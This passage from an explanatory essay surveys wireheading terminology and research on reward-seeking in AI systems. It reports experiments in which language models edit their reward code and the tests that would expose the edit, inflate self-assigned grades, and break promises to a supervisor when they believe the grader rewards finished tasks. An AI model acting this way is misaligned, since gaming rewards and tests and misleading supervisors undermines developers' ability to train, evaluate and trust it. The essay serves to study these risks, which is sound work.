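Turner responded to this line of criticism by saying that the essay had analyzed only the model-free case but that its lesson applied more widely. In Turner's view, a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for high reward, as with AIXI. Turner didn't count AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, because although it looks ahead through possible moves, it relies heavily on a trained network's estimate of who will win. Another commenter did count it, because at each step of its search the program picks the move with the highest sum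 of estimated value and exploration bonus. The classification matters little for tampering, since AlphaZero's search covers only moves on the board and so could not consider altering the score.

### The four terms

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* appeared on 24 November 2022, according to the wiki page *Wireheading*. Gao wrote it as a quick reference to four things that people were calling wireheading, and he kept that name for only one. The table applies his definitions to the trash robot.

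| Gao's term | Where the agent intervenes | Example | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming (or reward hacking) | In the world that the reward function measures | Tips out the bin and throws the same bottle away again | Can occur in any setting |
| Reward function input tampering | In what the reward function observes | Plays a recording of a full bin to the camera | Partial observation |
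| Reward function tampering | In the reward function itself | Changes the reward for each item from 1 to 100 | Embeddedness |
| Wireheading (narrow sense) | In the signal going into the RL algorithm | Writes the largest possible number into the register | Embeddedness |

Partial observation means that the reward function doesn't receive the whole state of the world, so it may be unable to distinguish two different states. Embedded agents always face this problem, but agents that aren't embedded can face it too. A reader of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* questioned this, asking whether an agent that can tamper with the input to its reward function is embedded by definition. A counterexample is a simulated robot in a video game whose reward is computed by a program from a picture of a simulated room. The robot could hide the trash by pushing a cupboard in front of it, but it can't touch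 the program, which runs outside the game.

The same example shows how close the first two terms are. Pushing the cupboard changes the world so that an intact reward function returns a high value its designers didn't intend, which is also Gao's definition of specification gaming. He distinguishes the two by saying that a specification gamer cares about the real world in the wrong way, while the three kinds of tampering all involve not caring about the real world. But two robots could push the same cupboard, one because it wants a tidy-looking room and the other because it wants a certain camera image, and an engineer who saw only the push couldn't tell which term applied.

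Gao lists virtual reality as an example of input tampering and meditation as a way for people to change their reward function. His examples of wireheading include setting the reward register and taking drugs that mimic dopamine. In a footnote, he warns that changing the reward function is not the same as changing the agent's goal, because the policy may never have had the reward function as its goal. If the robot whose goal is to get trash into the bin accidentally corrupts the reward code, its goal stays the same, at least until the altered rewards retrain it.

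In September, Gao's "typical example of wireheading" included tampering with the sensors "so everything looks good". By November, Gao classed this as input tampering and counted only interference with the signal itself as wireheading. The September claim that RL agents may well wirehead therefore doesn't imply that an agent will target the register in particular.

Gao doesn't explain why he considers the fourth kind the closest thing to a reward-maximizing policy. The reason may be that this robot wants a large number in the register, which is what the RL algorithm reads. If an engineer cut the wire between the reward code and the register, only this robot would lose anything.

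The narrow definition also excludes much of what people ordinarily mean by "wireheading". *Wireheading* defines the term as artificial stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers or, more broadly, any method of producing "counterfeit utility", such as gambling or cigarettes. The page also discusses an AI that is told to make people happy and does so by stimulating their brains. The people are wireheaded, but the AI's own reward machinery is working as designed, so in Gao's terms the AI is gaming its specification.

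Gao refers readers to the reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues, and one commenter thought it already described the kinds of wireheading well. Two of Everitt and Hutter's categories of tampering match Gao's, but their third is tampering with human feedback, whereas his is interference with the signal. The difference matters for systems that learn from human ratings. If an AI manipulates its raters into teaching the reward function to favor flattery, Everitt and Hutter would call that feedback tampering. Gao's list has no separate category for it, although it could count as input tampering or specification gaming, depending on what one includes in the reward function.

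The researcher Abram Demski had earlier divided wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. One of the paper's authors matched reward function tampering to the easy problem and feedback tampering to the hard one. Gao's list therefore covers the easy problem in more detail and has no term for the hard one.

### Carlsmith's "reward process"

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith drew on Gao's breakdown, but used the stages more than the names. Carlsmith used the term *reward process* for everything that happens between a model's behavior and the change to its weights. A system collects data about the behavior, a person or program evaluates the data, and a computer stores the resulting reward and uses it to update the model. Carlsmith starts this process at what Gao calls the sensors, but acknowledges that some training setups have no clear sensors and that the boundary is blurry.

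Carlsmith uses this boundary to define a *training-gamer* as a model that understands how developers are training it and deliberately aims to do well by some part of the reward process. He compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews, as opposed to one who tries to make good widgets. The robots that want a camera view, a high code output or a large number in the register would all be training-gamers if they understood their situation. The robot that wants trash in the bin would not be one, even if it scored just as well.

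Carlsmith usually treats the parts of the process as one thing, "reward on the episode", because they are tightly correlated during training. This is reasonable for Carlsmith's main question, whether a model would seek reward now to gain power later, but it hides the differences that matter to someone deciding whether to guard the camera or the register.

A footnote in *Scheming AIs* adds a possibility that Gao's terms leave out. A model could care about the output of a physical reward process, or about what some hypothetical evaluators *would* think of its behavior. The first model has a clear incentive to interfere with the process. It is less clear what the second would do, since overwriting a register doesn't change what the hypothetical evaluators would have thought. Carlsmith still worries that such a model might seek power for other reasons.

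In the footnote, Carlsmith also distinguishes models that care about a fixed reward process from those that care about whichever process is in use. For example, a model trained in 2023 might still try to satisfy the 2023 evaluators in 2024. It would have less reason to interfere with the new evaluators, but wherever their standards differed from the old ones, it would lose reward and training would push it to change. Carlsmith therefore thinks models are more likely to end up caring about the current process, which gives them a reason to predict how it will change and perhaps to manipulate it.

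## What experiments on language models have shown

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (June 2024), Carson Denison, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, the company's language model, on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by increasingly serious cheating. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then put the model in a new situation, which they did not train it on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

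The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that hadn't gone through the series of tasks never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

In Gao's terms this is reward function tampering, and the result mainly concerns how easily a policy comes to tamper. Turner, who gives the count as 8 in about 33,000, takes the result as evidence that trained systems don't care about their reward signal. The low rate does suggest that the model had no strong disposition to tamper. But Gao's argument is about what happens once an RL algorithm can reinforce the tampering, and even a low rate can give the algorithm something to reinforce. If a training run offered the same opportunity in 10,000 episodes and the rate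 held steady, the model would edit its reward about 14 times, or two or three times by Turner's count.

### Turner's second look

On 19 December 2025, Turner responded to people who kept asking whether reward is the optimization target after all, since language models "reward hack" so often. Turner wrote that "reward hacking" had referred to two different behaviors since at least 2016. One is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, such as hard-coding the expected test answers into a program that is supposed to calculate them. Turner thought that nearly everything observed in practice was specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had not been about.

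Turner withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking would probably have to arise early in RL to become a system's main goal, and that a system knows nothing about reward at that stage, just as people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before RL begins. If it already has thoughts about reward, RL can strengthen them.

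Turner gave two more reasons why reward optimization now seems more likely than it did in 2022. A model that has read many stories about clever AIs chasing reward may come to see itself as a clever AI and act accordingly. Turner also now thinks language models are easier to steer than expected, so a developer who wanted one to prioritize reward could probably just tell it to.

Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer, and proposed a test that could prove this wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which an RL-trained system, given a clear choice between doing the task and getting more reward without doing it, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behavior would have to come from standard RL, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations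 of doing so. If such a system does appear, Turner doubts that anyone will show that RL alone was responsible, for example by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI.

The requirement to influence the signal makes the test stricter than Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer, which depends only on what the agent chooses. A model that did everything to please its grader but never tampered with the reward mechanism would not meet the test. Turner acknowledged that nobody knew how to test reliably for this kind of motive. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AIs. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

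Some commenters doubted that the distinction mattered. One thought that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, since for them tampering with the test code counts as solving it. Another asked what a developer should do differently after learning that a model was a "true" reward optimizer, given that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied that protecting the reward machinery would become more important, and that a model that keeps learning after deployment might still have such a signal.

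A third commenter brought up an AI that was told to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. This looks like an attack on the measurement, but it also satisfies the literal instruction to make the number small. The commenter concluded that the distinction might not be very natural. Another suggested drawing the causal chain from the AI's actions to its reward and asking at which point the AI intervenes, or which point it is aiming at. This commenter counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and thought the diagram might have come from an old tweet of Gao's.

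The timer case counts as input tampering under this method. But observers can see the intervention without knowing the aim behind it, as with the robot that pushes a cupboard in front of the trash, so they need an experiment to find the aim.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering as easy as possible. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model graded its own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade was its reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answers from 0 to 1, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the third, the model did not grade itself. Any difference between the first two conditions must come from the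 link between grade and reward.

A short proof explains why they expected inflated grades. Suppose that a manipulating action $a_w$ always brings the maximum reward of 1, and that any honest action $a$ brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

$$Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

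If honest work earns at most 0.2, manipulating the grade is better by at least 0.8 in every state. This is a precise version of Gao's claim that the highest-scoring policies tamper. The proof assumes that manipulation is always available and works perfectly, which is true of a model that types its own grade but not of a robot whose computer is in a locked room.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both stayed around 0.20. The accuracy measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1. This may partly explain why the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on reward. Tying the grade to the reward increased the overrating by roughly 0.37, to about 0.92. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer,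 the overrating was only about 0.20. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while overrating its answers, so a model can learn to do a task and to game its reward at the same time.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and it fits Gao's narrow sense insofar as the model writes the number that the RL algorithm uses as reward. It could equally be called specification gaming, because the reward function ("return whatever grade the model gives") ran as written. The experiment shows that when tampering is part of a model's normal output, a model trained with a simple algorithm (REINFORCE) learns to do it within 500 rounds. It doesn't show that either model wanted reward, since each may have learned only to type high numbers, much as Gwern's simplest network learned to pull the left lever.

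Models can also find loopholes that are less obvious. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, including one that allows reward tampering and one based on self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

A looser link between grade and reward produced much less predictable results. In the toy project *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used each rating as the answer's reward. The message containing the rating earned reward only for naming a valid number, so training favored answers that the model would rate highly but didn't directly favor giving high ratings. In some runs the model learned to exploit this, and in one it ended up announcing that its answer was "a full Band 10/10". In others it claimed to have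 feelings, professed love for the universe or became a party loyalist.

All 60 runs started with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, and half also used the same wording to request a rating. Chance seems to have played a large part in where each run ended up, alongside the inductive biases that Gao mentioned.

### The grader's approval

None of these experiments was designed to distinguish a model that wants its grader's approval from one that wants to do what people intended. The two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, as Gao's robots do in the sealed room. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. For example, engineers might convince the trash robot that its reward function gives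 more reward for bottles placed upright in the bin, while its owner prefers them lying flat, and then watch how it places them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one harmless coding style, for example double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, because the model might imitate that AI. They did not put the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them there, or might recognize a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

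The experiment needs two opposing preferences because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early trials, the researchers told a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that EU law favored a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. If the documents say that the grader and the leadership disagree, the model can't please both.

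Let $R_1$ be the rate at which a model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ the rate when the preferences are swapped. The main measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make it possible to compare a style a model rarely uses with one it uses half the time.

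To check the method, the team first trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or the leadership). The method identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team then applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from an RL run of o3 that included no safety training. On average across three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. The checkpoints' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and weaker on some longer tasks.

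The team also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its coding task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training.

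The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty did make it mostly honest. That result is in some ways more awkward for developers, since a model that keeps its promises in a test may be doing so because it thinks the grader is checking.

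This is evidence of a preference for the grader's approval, but not of tampering, because the experiments didn't give the models a reward register to overwrite. It also wouldn't meet Turner's test. The method can't show which part of the reward process a model cares about. It would distinguish the robot that wants trash in the bin from the other three, but it wouldn't distinguish those three from one another, because they would all place their bottles to suit the reward function. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that people who worry about reward-seekers should also consider similar motivations that carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal.

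The result is most relevant to the algorithm, one of Gao's three factors, which covers both how much optimization is applied and which policies it tends to reach. Either the algorithm's inductive biases favored wanting approval over wanting what developers intend, or thinking about the grader earned extra reward, as Christiano had predicted.

There is some evidence that representing the grader earns a model extra reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that when researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI,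 and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the cheats, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing test files. In Gao's terms, editing the tests that determine reward is reward function tampering, though many people would call it specification gaming.

Models don't always reveal such motives in their reasoning. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account, includes an example in which a user asked a checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents that misbehaved in an OpenAI evaluation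 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it was scored.

The upward trend comes from a single training run. The first attempt to find it elsewhere was *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), which applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks that a program can check. It did not find the effect. This may mean that Olmo's training didn't make it a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get the documents right, and had warned that a null result on a new model could also mean that the method wasn't working properly. The failed replication is a good reason not to assume that all RL has this effect, but it is only weak evidence about o3.

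Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This wouldn't show that the models don't want approval, because a model that wants approval would also stop cheating if it came to believe that graders penalize cheating.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

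If RL made o3 more attentive to its grader, developers would like to know which features of training were responsible. One approach borrows from evolutionary biology. Suppose the trash robot thinks about its grader in 1% of its runs, and bins eight items on average in those runs and six in the others. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

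Here $z$ is 1 for runs with the trait and 0 for the rest, $\bar z$ is the share of runs that have it, and $w$ is the weight that training gives a run, with average $\bar w$. If the weight is the reward, one update takes the share from 1% to about 1.33%. After about 16 such updates, the robot thinks about its grader in half its runs. Real algorithms weight runs in more complicated ways, but the equation requires only that the trait correlate with reward, so thinking about the grader would spread even if it just tended to occur in runs that went well for other reasons.

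*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. The Price equation tracked these changes closely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

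*Physics of RL*, whose author thanked van der Weij for comments, had proposed a similar effect nine months earlier, along with a possible mechanism. On a single task, training can favor reasoning about reward if it scores better from the start or improves faster than habits specific to the task. Training on many tasks can favor it further. A robot that gets better at working out what its grader wants in the kitchen may also do better in the garage, where its habits for handling kitchen trash are useless. This requires the reasoning to carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter objected that this account leaves out how difficult learning is. If thinking about the grader adds only a little to skills the robot needs anyway, improving those skills might be a better use of training.

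This work makes inductive biases, one of Gao's factors, something researchers could measure. It is less informative about tampering. When another commenter asked whether the toy model in *Physics of RL* was meant to separate wireheading from specification gaming, its author replied that it wasn't. The toy model treats an AI that reasons about what its grader wants the same as one that reasons about what number is stored at a certain place in memory.
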